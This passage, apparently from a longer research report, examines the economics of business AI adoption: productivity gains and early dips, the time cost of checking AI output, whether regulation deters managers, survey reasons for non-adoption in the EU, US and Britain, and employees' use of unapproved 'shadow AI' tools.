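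American finance executives reported larger gains. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 of them between November 2025 and January 2026, and on average they believed AI had raised labour productivity at their firms by 1.8% in 2025. Their answers about how AI had changed revenue and employment implied smaller gains of about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue lags behind and doesn't yet capture improvements in quality. Time spent checking AI's work could also explain some of the gap, since an executive may notice that a report now takes an hour less to draft and overlook the 40 minutes a colleague spends verifying it. Optimism would also lead executives to overestimate the gains.

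*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found a bigger gain with a stronger method, using data on more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and the United States. Productive firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so comparing adopters with other firms would be misleading. The study instead assigned each European firm the adoption rate of similar American firms, which the European firm's own success can't influence. It estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment. This estimate could still be misleading if the industries that adopted AI fastest in America were becoming more productive in Europe for other reasons.

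Medium-sized and large firms got most of the benefit, and investment in software, data or staff training increased it. The J-curve theory would predict this. The pattern would also fit a large fixed cost of oversight, which big firms can spread over more work. But big firms also tend to have better data and more specialists, and training employees to use AI is different from training them to check it.

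### Is there a dip?

The best evidence of an early loss comes from American factories. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to collect data for 2017 and 2021, before most firms had access to generative AI. Industrial AI includes systems that inspect products for defects. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, based on a mandatory survey of about 28,500 plants.

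Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use went with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. The researchers then used a statistical method that isolates plants that would not have adopted AI in slightly different circumstances, and estimated a loss of about 44%. They warn that this figure doesn't apply to well-prepared firms. Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster on average. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use went with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021.

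McElheran and colleagues attribute the early losses to real disruption as well as mismeasurement. Plants with more AI held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. The losses were concentrated in older plants, where about half of the loss was linked to giving up structured management practices, such as routines for monitoring production and fixing problems. These practices are not controls on AI, but the finding counts somewhat against blaming slow gains on too much oversight, because productivity at these plants fell as management became less structured.

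Profits at large companies show a similar pattern. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate companies' AI use from 1 to 5, based on their annual filings from 2016 to 2025. In 2025, 11% had integrated AI deeply into their business. Profit margins followed a J-curve from no adoption to deep adoption, but AI use was not significantly linked to revenue per employee. Yu and colleagues make no causal claim, and profitable firms may find deep integration easier to afford. *How Organizations Use AI*, an OpenAI study by Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), found that the companies that buy OpenAI's main product for businesses were already larger and spent more on research and administration than others.

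Kikuchi reports a much larger dip at American banks, but the evidence is much weaker. The study covers 809 financial institutions from 2018 to 2025 and estimates that adopting generative AI cut return on equity, which is profit as a share of shareholders' capital, by 4.28 percentage points. For a bank that normally earns 12%, that would be more than a third of its profit, and it is hard to believe that new software and some data scientists would cost that much. Kikuchi dates adoption from a bank's first mention of generative AI in a regulatory filing, but a bank may mention AI only as a risk, or may use it for a year before mentioning it. The causal estimate also treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as an outside shock, and turmoil among American regional banks followed within months. That turmoil could account for part of the fall in profits if banks that mention AI were hit harder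 than the others.

Smaller banks lost 5.17 points and larger ones 1.29, although Kikuchi had predicted that large banks with complicated old systems would lose more. Kikuchi also concludes that regulation makes the J-curve steeper, but the study can't show that because it covers only one heavily regulated industry, with no lightly regulated one for comparison.

Few productivity studies measure governance separately. A firm that becomes less productive after adopting AI may be building controls, but it may also be retraining staff, replacing equipment or using the system badly. Researchers who observe only total output and hours can't tell these causes apart. Studies of individual tasks can come closer to isolating the effect of oversight, because they can measure how long people spend checking the AI's work.

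### When checking takes longer than it saves

AI saves working time on a task only if

d + c + p × r < T

where *d* is the time needed to get a draft from the AI, *c* is the time to check it, *p* is the share of drafts that need correction, *r* is the time a correction takes, and *T* is the time the task takes by the old method.

A claims handler at the hypothetical insurer has just settled a claim and has to write to the customer explaining the decision. Writing the letter without AI takes 20 minutes. Getting a draft from the AI takes 2 minutes and checking it takes 4, and one draft in five needs another 10 minutes of correction. The average is 2 + 4 + (1/5 × 10) = 8 minutes, which saves 12. The handler already knows the facts, so mistakes are easy to spot. Even if every draft needed correction, the letter would take 16 minutes, which still saves 4.

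The same handler gains nothing from AI when summarising a customer's 60-page medical file. Doing this by hand takes 30 minutes of reading and 10 of writing. The AI produces a summary in 2 minutes, but it may have left out an old back injury, and the only way to find out is to read the file. The handler still spends 30 minutes reading, plus 5 comparing the file with the summary, and one summary in four needs 20 minutes of correction. The average total is 2 + 30 + 5 + (1/4 × 20) = 42 minutes, 2 more than by hand.

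Even if the model never made a mistake, the handler would still need 37 minutes for the summary, because nobody would know the summary was right without reading the file. Most of the gain from a more reliable model comes only when the firm decides to check less, and whether that is safe depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

The formula doesn't account for differences in what people's time costs. A draft that saves a junior employee 20 minutes but takes 15 minutes of a senior lawyer's time may lose money. The formula also leaves out errors the checker misses and the time a finished draft spends waiting to be read.

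### Checking time in software development

Software companies have some of the best data on checking, because their tools record each change to the code and its review. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a synthesis of research up to September 2026, describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. With autonomous AI agents, developers saved 180% more changes to their code, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of versions released to users by 30%.

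A gap like this can arise even if review times don't change. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, with 36 spent writing code and 64 on planning, review, testing and everything else. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast, the 36 hours shrink to 13 and the release takes 77 hours. The same team can then produce 30% more releases. But the 64 hours include much more than oversight, and developers may also release less often because users don't want more versions. The gap between 180% and 30% is therefore an upper limit on the effect of oversight.

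At Google, according to Bhati, a developer spends about 60 minutes on average getting a change through review, on top of the reviewer's own time. Governance overhead is only the extra review that AI creates, either through more changes or through closer checks on each one. Most of that hour doesn't count, because Google reviewed code long before AI could write it. Developers also throw away much of the code that agents write; in a Stanford collection of 6,000 real working sessions, only 44% of it survived into the developers' saved changes.

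*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of 67 sources, cites records from more than 10,000 developers. The number of changes accepted into shared code rose by 98% and the time spent on review rose by 91%, but the organisations' delivery of software stayed flat. If the 91% refers to total review time, review kept pace with the extra code and each change took slightly less time to review than before. If it refers to time per change, total review time almost quadrupled, and reviewers probably became the bottleneck.

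Some teams seem to respond by letting more errors through. Bhati cites Google's 2025 DORA study of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, which linked greater use of AI to faster delivery but less stable software. The study can't show that AI caused the instability, but weaker checking could plausibly explain the link. A team that let more errors through would look productive in a count of releases but would have to make repairs later.

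Developers' impressions of how much AI speeds them up are unreliable. In early 2025 the research group METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in code they knew well. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower. Coding tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. The developers' misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask executives how much time AI saves.

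### Investment or recurring cost?

Some oversight is clearly an investment. A firm that writes an AI policy or trains people to recognise typical errors can use the results for years. Human checking, by contrast, has to be repeated for every draft. It has lasting value only if the checkers record the errors they find and the firm uses the records, for example to identify a type of question on which the AI is reliable.

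How long a control remains useful matters as much as what it costs. Suppose a firm spends €40,000 on testing a system. If the results hold for four years, testing costs €10,000 a year. If the vendor replaces the model every six months and the firm has to start again each time, testing costs €80,000 a year and is in effect a running cost. The firm can reuse its test questions, but someone has to judge the new model's answers. Frequent model updates make AI more capable, but they also shorten the life of the controls firms have built around it.

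Farrag argues that software teams have invested too little in governance, and that developers give the AI vague instructions, get code quickly, and then spend the time they saved on review and repair. Farrag recommends detailed written specifications that automatic tests can enforce, which take longer at the start. The argument is sensible, and it fits the factories that lost productivity as they abandoned good management practices. But the direct evidence is thin. It includes a four-month pilot with three teams, which Farrag describes as illustrative.

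National productivity figures can't show whether oversight is an investment or a recurring cost, because firms building useful controls and firms wasting time on useless ones both look unproductive at first. Researchers would need to follow the same tasks for two or three years and record hours of oversight separately from other work. If a firm's early spending on oversight is an investment, the hours of checking per thousand outputs should fall as its procedures improve, with no increase in the errors that reach customers. If the hours stay level, oversight is a recurring cost. If the hours fall but more errors reach customers, the firm has become less careful.

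A comparison between teams would make the results more convincing. A company with several offices could give them all the same AI tool but introduce a new review procedure in half of them six months earlier than in the rest. Comparing output per hour, including the reviewers' hours, would show how deep the dip was and whether it ended. The hypothetical insurer already logs every answer and the name of the employee who approved it. To measure how long checking takes, it would only have to add the times at which that employee opened and approved the draft.

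## Do rules and internal reviews slow AI adoption?

Rules and reviews probably slow AI adoption somewhat, but they don't explain why most firms haven't started using it. In the EU, about seven firms in ten neither use AI nor have ever considered using it. Legal worries are more common among large firms and firms about to adopt AI. The best causal evidence comes from an experiment on American managers conducted before generative AI products existed.

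### An experiment on managers

*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether managers plan to use less AI after reading about a law that applies to it. The effect sizes here come from the working paper on the same experiment, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019). In August 2019 the researchers recruited managers through an online survey company and kept the answers of 1,245 who worked in health care, transport or retail at American businesses with at least 50 employees.

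Every manager first read that early adopters of AI were beginning to profit from it. A control group then read that businesses needed to think about strategy, bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of the law. The others instead read one of four messages about regulation. All the managers then said how many business processes, from 0 to 10 or more, they would adopt AI in over the following year. The average was 3.4, and the percentages below are relative to it.

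| Message | What managers read | Change in planned processes |
|---|---|---|
| General AI law | A proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act would make firms disclose their AI systems and report the effects to a government agency | −0.55 (16%) |
| Industry regulator | The regulator for the manager's own industry was working on AI | −0.39 (11%), not statistically significant |
| Existing law | Firms are already liable for negligent or discriminatory use of AI | −0.62 (18%) |
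| Data privacy law | A new Californian law would make firms disclose how they use and store personal data | −0.44 (13%) |

Each manager read a randomly assigned message, so apart from sampling error, the messages must have caused the differences. The sampling error is large enough that the true effect of the general-law message could be anything from almost nothing to about one process.

Reminding managers of existing law had the largest estimated effect, even though it did not change their firms' duties or liability. Part of the apparent reaction to new regulation may therefore be fear of being sued, which a government would not remove by dropping its plans for an AI law.

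Lee and colleagues conclude that industry-specific regulation deters managers less than a general law. The evidence for this is weak. The two estimates differ by 0.17 of a process, and each has a standard error of about 0.25. The industry result also averages three very different messages. Transport managers read that their regulator was removing obstacles to self-driving vehicles, so their responses are a poor test of a rule's effect. In retail, the message about the regulator cut AI adoption plans by about 21%, as much as the general law did.

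Health-care managers read about the strictest regime, in which the Food and Drug Administration would approve AI products before firms could sell them, yet their plans to adopt AI fell by only about 3%. Perhaps a strict procedure run by a familiar regulator worries managers less than a vague duty to an unnamed agency. This is only a hypothesis, because the estimate's margin of error is nearly 20 percentage points either way.

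Managers of small firms, which the study defines as having revenue under $10 million, reacted more strongly. Each of the four messages lowered their plans by 16–22%, compared with 2–11% at larger firms, where none of the declines was statistically significant. Fixed compliance costs would produce this pattern, but the gap between small and large firms could be due to chance for each message taken separately.

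Fixed costs can't be the whole explanation, however. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have applied only to firms with receipts of at least $50 million or with personal data on more than a million consumers. The message didn't mention these thresholds, and most of the small firms whose managers cut their plans would have been exempt. In a real firm, someone would probably have asked a lawyer and learned of the exemption. But a small firm without a lawyer might drop its plans, and the law would then deter a firm it doesn't cover.

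The managers also divided an imaginary AI budget among six uses. Those who read about the general AI law gave 3.0 percentage points more to developing an AI strategy, which received 14.6% on average, and 2.2 points more to hiring people to run AI systems. They gave 2.3 points less to training existing staff and 1.7 points less to buying AI from vendors. The evidence is stronger for the increase in strategy spending than for the cuts. The total budget did not measurably change.

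Managers of small firms moved 5.8 points into strategy and took 4.6 points out of training, while managers of large firms put 5.4 points more into hiring people to run AI. Cutting training could reduce the productivity firms gain from AI, since Aldasoro and colleagues found larger gains at firms that invested in it. But all four messages made managers attach more importance to safety, which is one purpose of such laws.

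The experiment measured intentions, as the researchers acknowledge in their Brookings summary for policymakers, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* The managers answered a few minutes after reading a paragraph, and nobody checked what their firms did later. The sample is also odd, because about 77% of the managers said their business already used machine learning, more than three times the share of American factories that McElheran and colleagues found using any AI in 2021. Either these managers worked at unusually advanced firms or many of them counted ordinary software as AI.

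Adopting AI has also become much easier since 2019, when a firm usually needed its own data, engineers and a project budget. A manager worried about the law could stop such a project at the planning stage. Now a firm can start by buying a few chatbot subscriptions. Reading a paragraph about legal liability would probably deter fewer managers from doing that, though it might still deter them from connecting the chatbot to customer records.

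### Why firms without AI have not adopted it

Official surveys cover firms' actual decisions, but they differ in which firms are asked. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* uses responses that the US Census Bureau collected between November 2025 and February 2026. Among firms in the state with no plans to use AI in the next six months, 63% said AI did not apply to their business. About 22% cited privacy or security, about the same share cited a lack of knowledge about AI, and 7% cited cost. Firms could give several reasons, and Smith finds that North Carolina's results closely track the national ones.

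The 22% figure only partly reflects concern about rules. A firm worried about privacy may fear a lawsuit, or it may fear that its customer list will reach a competitor, which would worry it even if no law existed.

European firms look far more worried about the law, but the figures cover only firms that had considered AI and were not using it. According to Eurostat data for 2025, quoted in the AI Council at BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, 53.61% of these firms cited unclear legal consequences as a reason for not using AI. Data protection was cited by 52.72% and a lack of expertise by 70.31%, while only 17.79% said AI would not be useful. These firms made up 11.1% of firms with at least ten employees, so those citing legal uncertainty were about 6% of all firms that size (0.5361 × 11.1%).

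About 20% of the firms used AI in 2025, and roughly 69% had neither used nor considered it. Eurostat has no data on why those 69% had not. In *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, Markeviciute (2026) notes that only about 2% of medium-sized and large companies call AI useless for their business, and infers that most companies see its value. This overlooks the missing data, because a firm that had never considered AI could not be part of that 2%, however dismissive its managers were.

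If every firm that cited legal uncertainty had adopted AI, the European rate would have been 26% instead of 20%. That would be a big increase, but clearer law alone would almost certainly achieve less, because many firms gave more than one reason for not adopting AI. A firm that gets clear legal advice but has nobody to run the system will still not adopt it. The 6% excludes firms that never considered AI because they had heard it was legally risky, and the survey provides no way to count them.

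Legal uncertainty matters more in large firms. The table combines figures from the AI Council at BCCI and Markeviciute. Its last column divides the share of firms citing legal uncertainty by the share not using AI.

| Employees | Firms using AI | Firms not using AI that cite legal uncertainty, as a share of all firms | As a share of firms not using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 20% | 6% | 7% |
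| 50–249 | 30% | 7.5% | 11% |
| 250 or more | 55% | 8% | 18% |

Large firms report legal concerns more often than small ones partly because they are more likely to have considered AI, and a firm discovers legal problems only when it has a specific use in mind. Despite these concerns, large firms use AI far more often than small ones, so the figures don't show that they are more timid.

The British government's survey is easier to interpret because interviewers put the question to every firm. For *AI Adoption Research*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), they telephoned 3,500 businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025. Asked what had prevented them from adopting AI, now or in the past, 71% said they had found no use for it and 60% said they lacked skills. Far fewer, 28%, cited unclear or uncertain regulation. Among firms that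 planned to adopt AI, the share was 43%, so in Britain, too, the law matters more to firms that are close to using AI.

Britain has no general AI law, so the 28% can't be objecting to the burden of one. Some may have had data protection law in mind. Others were unhappy that there were too few rules. A mid-sized retailer told DSIT's interviewers that "currently there really isn't any" government regulation of AI. An architecture practice wanted to know who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building design. A clear rule on liability might make that practice more willing to use AI, even if it added some paperwork.

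Internal reviews can't be holding back many British firms, because few have them. DSIT also commissioned 100 longer interviews, in which very few businesses reported internal guidelines on using AI responsibly. Most said a person always reviewed AI output, but the reviewer was usually whoever had used the tool, with no set procedure. This check takes time, but the firm can start using AI without waiting for a committee to meet.

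### Firms that already use AI

Firms that already use AI have different problems. In the British survey, 26% of them said unclear regulation was hindering wider use or had done so in the past, as did 39% of the large firms among them. Large firms also cited cost (43%) and complicated data (39%) more than average, so regulation is only one of several obstacles that become more common with size. Lack of skills was the most common obstacle, cited by 54% of all AI users. About a fifth reported no technical obstacles.

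This seems to contradict the experiment, in which small firms reacted more strongly to regulation, but the two results are compatible if small and large firms respond differently to the same worry. A small firm that is unsure about the law may drop its project, as the managers of small firms planned to do, and then it no longer appears in the survey as a user of AI. A large firm can afford to keep the project and hire people to make it acceptable, as the managers of large firms planned. The project then takes longer, and the firm goes on reporting regulation as a hindrance. Neither study followed firms over time, so this explanation is untested.

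Reviews also cause more delay as a firm uses more AI, because proposals start to queue. Suppose the hypothetical insurer's approval committee can decide two proposals a month. If departments submit one a month, each gets a prompt decision. If they submit three, the backlog grows by one a month. After a year, twelve proposals are waiting and a new one will wait six months, even though each review takes no longer than before. If the insurer lets half of the proposals skip the committee because they are low-risk, only one and a half arrive each month and the backlog shrinks. When a firm has dozens of proposals, the committee may limit how fast it adopts AI, and some employees may start to evade review.

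Good data on these delays are scarce. In DSIT's survey, 71% of firms that had deployed AI said they had considered it for about a year beforehand. Respondents answered to the nearest year, so a two-month committee review would not show up in the results. The year also includes time spent comparing products, finding the money and persuading colleagues.

Companies that sell security and governance products publish much more dramatic numbers. In research published by one security vendor, 82.9% of 152 respondents reported delays. The small sample is a minor weakness, giving a margin of error of about six percentage points even if it was random. A more serious one is that respondents can count a two-day wait as a delay, and the percentage doesn't show how long the waits were or whether they prevented any harm. The vendor also benefits from a high figure because it sells products that are supposed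 to solve the problem. The result is reasonable evidence that delays are common at firms like those in the sample, but not that governance costs those firms much.

Surveys by public bodies suggest that firms find it harder to move beyond light use of AI than to start using it. The European Central Bank found that 70% of surveyed firms in the euro area used AI but only 7% used it intensively, according to PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered ‘Intensive’ AI Users* (2026). Nearly half of the firms that weren't using AI in 2025 planned to invest in it in 2026. A Eurobarometer survey, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), found that 42% of small and mid-sized companies used AI or automated management tools. Most of those companies described their use as limited and experimental.

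The main obstacles to wider AI use in the Eurobarometer results were high costs and a shortage of skills, not regulation. But these categories overlap with governance. A firm that can't find anyone to judge an AI system's accuracy will report a skills shortage, and a firm that has to pay for testing will report high costs. Survey answers about "regulation" therefore probably understate how much oversight slows firms that want to use AI for important work. They could also overstate it, because managers can blame the law for projects they haven't got round to.

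### Do rules explain a European lag?

Official figures don't clearly show that Europe is behind America in AI adoption, though critics of EU regulation often blame it for holding back adoption. In 2025, 20.0% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in Europe* on data.europa.eu, the EU's open data portal. The US Census Bureau put the rate for American firms at about 18% late that year. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the European rate was 55%, compared with 37% in America the following spring.

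The figures also don't show that Europe is ahead. Eurostat leaves out the financial sector and firms with fewer than ten employees, while the Census figure covers employers of every size. Eurostat also asks about eight specific technologies, including text mining, while the Census Bureau asks about general AI use over the past two weeks. A firm that has run text-mining software for years may recognise it on Eurostat's list but not think of it as AI when the Census Bureau asks. Ipsos' *Making AI work for Europe* (2026) reviewed about 70 studies and found that estimates of European adoption varied widely with the definition, wording and date.

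Europe may still lag in how intensively firms use AI, which these surveys barely measure. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* assumes this lag and argues that a shortage of capital and skills explains it better than the AI Act. It cites OECD figures showing that about three-quarters of venture capital for AI in 2025, around $194 billion, went to American firms. The funding gap helps explain why Europe has few AI developers, but not why a wholesaler in Sofia has no chatbot, since it can rent an American one for a few euros a month.

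The case that a lack of skills slows adoption is stronger. Lack of expertise is the most common reason firms gave Eurostat, and the second most common in the British survey. Even so, complaints about skills are a poor guide to what holds a country back. Markeviciute reports that medium-sized firms in Denmark and Finland, which normally lead Europe in AI adoption, were among the most likely to cite a lack of expertise. Firms there may have tried harder to use AI and discovered what expertise they lacked.

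AI adoption differs widely between countries under the same EU law. In Germany, 37% of firms used AI in 2026, including 73% of large firms, according to *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class*, from the German statistics office, Destatis. In 2025, the rates were 8.55% in Bulgaria and 5.21% in Romania, and one more year of growth wouldn't close the gap with Germany. Bulgarian firms that had considered AI were also slightly less likely than the EU average to cite legal uncertainty, at 50.29%. EU law can't explain these differences, but it could still reduce adoption by a similar amount in every member state, which a comparison between them would not reveal.

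Industry mix explains some of the variation. In 2025, more than 60% of European information and communication firms used AI, compared with 40% in professional and scientific services and generally less than 12% in construction, transport and hospitality. If two countries had the same adoption rate in each industry, but one had five more software or telecoms firms and five fewer builders per hundred firms, that country's overall rate would be 2.4 percentage points higher (5% × (60 − 12)). That could account for a small gap between Europe and America, but not for the gap between Germany and Romania.

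Trends over time don't settle the question either. EU adoption rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20.0% in 2025, and the AI Act came into force midway through that period. Part of the increase came from Eurostat adding an eighth technology to its definition in 2025. Among firms that had considered AI, the share citing legal uncertainty barely changed, from 52.52% in 2024 to 53.61% in 2025. The Act did not stop adoption from growing, but generative AI was becoming better and cheaper over the same two years, and adoption might have grown faster without the Act.

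Answering this convincingly would require comparing similar uses of AI, some covered by a law and some not. For the AI Act's heaviest duties, that comparison won't be possible until December 2027. The closest causal evidence comes from older technologies. Lee and colleagues cite research finding that most privacy laws, including those for medical records, slowed the adoption of new technology.

Insurance would be a good place to study whether the AI Act slows adoption. The Act's high-risk category includes pricing for health insurance but not for motor insurance, and many insurers sell both, with the same lawyers and data scientists and often the same vendors. If the duties on high-risk systems deter firms, AI pricing should spread more slowly in health insurance than in motor insurance as the deadline approaches. Health data is more sensitive, which made insurers cautious long before the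 Act, so researchers would have to compare changes in adoption, not levels, across the two lines of business.

The postponement of the deadline could help show why firms hold back. Insurers deterred by the cost of compliance had little reason to revive abandoned health-pricing projects, since they would still have to pay eventually. Those deterred by uncertainty should resume their projects as the missing technical standards appear. EIOPA already surveys insurers about their use of AI and could collect most of the necessary data by asking when each pricing project started, stopped and went live.

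## Do oversight costs push employees towards unapproved AI tools?

Slow approval and heavy restrictions probably push some employees towards using AI for work without their employer's approval, known as shadow AI. These controls are unlikely to be the main cause, because few employees face strict rules about AI. Many more have no approved tool, a poor one or no clear policy. Researchers have rarely measured unapproved use before and after an employer changed its rules, so most of the evidence comes from surveys, several of them by companies that sell protection against shadow AI.

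### The employee's choice

An employee whose department is waiting for the approval committee can open a free chatbot on a phone within a minute. The employee gains from doing so if

u + w > q × P + k

Here *u* is how much more useful the unapproved tool is than the approved one, *w* is the value of the waiting it avoids, *q* is the chance of detection, *P* is the employee's loss if punished, and *k* is the weight the employee gives to the risk for the firm and its customers. Gains and losses must all be in the same unit, such as hours a year.

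Suppose a claims handler at the hypothetical insurer can save five hours a month with a public chatbot. The insurer is reviewing a tool that would save four hours a month, and the review takes three months. Over a year, using the chatbot would save 24 hours more than waiting for the tool. Twelve of those come from saving an extra hour each month (12 × 1), and the other 12 from not waiting three months to save the four hours a month the tool would offer (3 × 4). The handler puts the chance of detection at 5% and would mind a formal warning as much as losing 200 hours, so the expected penalty is equivalent to losing 10 hours. Worry about customers' data counts for another 10. The 24 hours gained outweigh these 20, so the handler uses the chatbot. If the review took one month, the gain would be 16 hours and the handler would wait.

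A stricter rule can change both sides of this comparison. More monitoring raises the expected penalty, but an extra legal sign-off delays the approved tool and makes bypassing the rules more tempting. The table applies the formula to 100 employees who are like the handler, except that the chatbot's extra usefulness is spread evenly among them from 0 to 20 hours a year.

| Policy | Wait for approved tool | Chance of detection | Employees who gain from shadow AI |
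|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 3 months | 5% | 60 |
| More monitoring | 3 months | 8% | 30 |
| More monitoring and a longer review | 5 months | 8% | 70 |
| Original monitoring, shorter review | 1 month | 5% | 20 |

In this example, which uses invented figures, monitoring alone halves shadow AI, but monitoring combined with a longer review increases it. The example illustrates that a stricter rule reduces shadow AI only if it adds more to the expected penalty than to the inconvenience.

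Under a complete ban, the approved tool never arrives, so the handler would have to give up all 60 hours a year. To deter the handler, the insurer would have to raise the chance of detection above 25%, which is hard when the chatbot runs on a private phone.

Employees also tend to give the risk too little weight, because most of the harm from a leak falls on the firm and its customers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI on company computers, reports that Samsung banned generative AI for its staff in 2023 after some of them uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Using the chatbot helped those employees work faster, but Samsung bore the risk of losing its secrets.

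Unapproved AI tools can benefit some employees much more than others. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) is an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom secretly used AI at companies that prohibited it. They feared being slower and less productive without it. Three used it on personal laptops to keep it off company devices. Another participant, who sometimes manages colleagues, had ignored their unapproved use because their work seemed to improve. A manager who does this lowers the chance of punishment almost to zero, whatever the written policy.

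### The compliance budget

The formula treats the AI rule as if it were the only one an employee had to follow. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, looked at security rules as a whole. They interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't comply, and found that people weighed the drawbacks and benefits to themselves. Employees will put up with a certain amount of effort on security, their "budget", and comply less once the work exceeds it.

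Suppose an employee tolerates 30 minutes of security work a week, and passwords, file encryption and training already take 25. A new form for requesting AI tools adds 10 minutes, for a total of 35. The employee will now skip something, quite possibly the AI form, since a free chatbot makes it easy to avoid. Even a reasonable AI rule can therefore fail because other rules already take up employees' time. The insurer might reduce shadow AI by abolishing a password rule that achieves little. Beautement and colleagues recommend using employees' limited tolerance for security work where compliance matters most.

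The idea is plausible, but 17 interviews can't establish how much effort people will tolerate or whether everyone has a limit. The interviews also weren't about AI, which gives employees a stronger reason to break a rule than most security shortcuts do, because using a chatbot can save an afternoon while skipping a password change saves a minute. Punishment makes breaking the rules riskier but doesn't make following them any easier. Two of the same researchers and a colleague observed in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) that many organisations still relied on prohibitions and sanctions.

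### Why estimates run from 27% to 88%

Surveys of shadow AI cover different people and count different things, so their results can seem to contradict each other. The lowest well-known figure comes from 1Password, which sells software for managing passwords and access. 1Password (2025) surveyed 5,200 desk-based workers in six countries. Overall, 27% had used unapproved AI tools, according to Particle.news' *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds*, and national rates ranged from 25% in the United States to 30% in Singapore.

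BlackFog, which sells software to stop data theft, reported that 49% of its 2,000 respondents used unapproved AI tools. The respondents all worked at British or American companies with more than 500 employees, according to IT Brief's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). The Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that Cybernews, a security news site, found a rate of 59% among just over 1,000 American employees. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* gives figures from TrustedTech, an IT services company, of 65% for decision-makers and 31% for other staff.

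The highest figure is 88%, the share of respondents with access to company AI who also used personal AI tools for work. It comes from a survey of 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries by the research and advisory firm Gartner in early 2026, as reported in Dynamic Business' *Turns out employees do not trust the AI tools their companies picked for them*.

| Sponsor | Group the figure covers | What it counts | Result |
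|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | Desk-based workers in six countries | Unapproved AI tools | 27% |
| TrustedTech | Staff below decision-maker level | Shadow AI | 31% |
| BlackFog | Staff of large British and American firms | Unapproved AI tools | 49% |
| Cybernews | American employees | Tools without formal approval | 59% |
| TrustedTech | Decision-makers | Shadow AI | 65% |
| Gartner | Workers who already have company AI | Personal AI tools used for work | 88% |

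The 88% covers only workers whose employer provides AI. If half of all workers had company AI, 44% of all workers would have it and also use personal tools. Gartner counted the use of personal tools, which an employer may allow, so some of the 88% may not have broken any rule.

The mix of respondents matters almost as much, because including more decision-makers can make a survey's figure much higher. TrustedTech's two rates give an average of 34% if a tenth of the sample are decision-makers, and 48% if half are.

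In BlackFog's survey, 86% of respondents used AI at work at least weekly. Only about 41% of the American workforce used generative AI for work at all in late 2025, so neither BlackFog's 49% nor Cybernews's 59% can apply to American workers as a whole. BlackFog's results imply that about 57% of regular AI users used unapproved tools (49 ÷ 86). If the same share of the 41% did so, that would be about 23% of the workforce, which is close to 1Password's result for American desk workers. This calculation is rough, but it makes a figure of around a quarter much more believable than a half.

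The survey figures could also be too low, because people hide their use of AI. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide in which 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI at work and 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies. The 44% covers more than shadow AI, because an employee can break a policy by putting confidential data into an approved tool. Some people who hide their use from an employer will also hide it from a survey, although the surveys' sponsors gain from a high figure.

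The US Census Bureau has no such interest. Its data in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* show that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of American firms around the end of 2025, five percentage points more than the share of firms that used it in a business function. So in at least 5% of firms, workers used AI although the firm reported no use in a business function. The true share is higher, because some other firms used AI in a business function but their workers didn't use it for their tasks. Firms where only workers used AI account for at least 9% of employment.

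These figures confirm that employees sometimes start using AI before their firm does, but they don't measure shadow AI. Whoever answered for the firm knew about the use, and some of it may have been allowed. A bookkeeper at a small company with no AI policy, for example, breaks no rule by asking a chatbot for help.

### Managers go round the rules too

Shadow AI is more common among senior staff, who make the rules. In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers used it, compared with 59% of all respondents. Under the formula, this is plausibly because an hour saved is worth more to someone who is highly paid, and because few people are in a position to discipline an executive.

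Controls may drive some managers away from approved tools. TrustedTech found that decision-makers were more likely than other staff to believe their employer monitored AI use, and Help Net Security suggests that some avoid approved platforms because they don't want colleagues to see how much they rely on AI. Logging would make the approved tool less attractive to them. But managers may just know more about monitoring than their staff, and the survey results are consistent with both explanations.

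One apparent confirmation of the gap between managers and staff may not be independent. In June 2026, Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, reported that 69% of top executives put speed before security, compared with 37% of frontline staff, according to Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026). BlackFog had published the same two percentages in January, for top executives and administrative staff. Teramind surveyed 300 security leaders, so its figures on frontline staff probably came from elsewhere.

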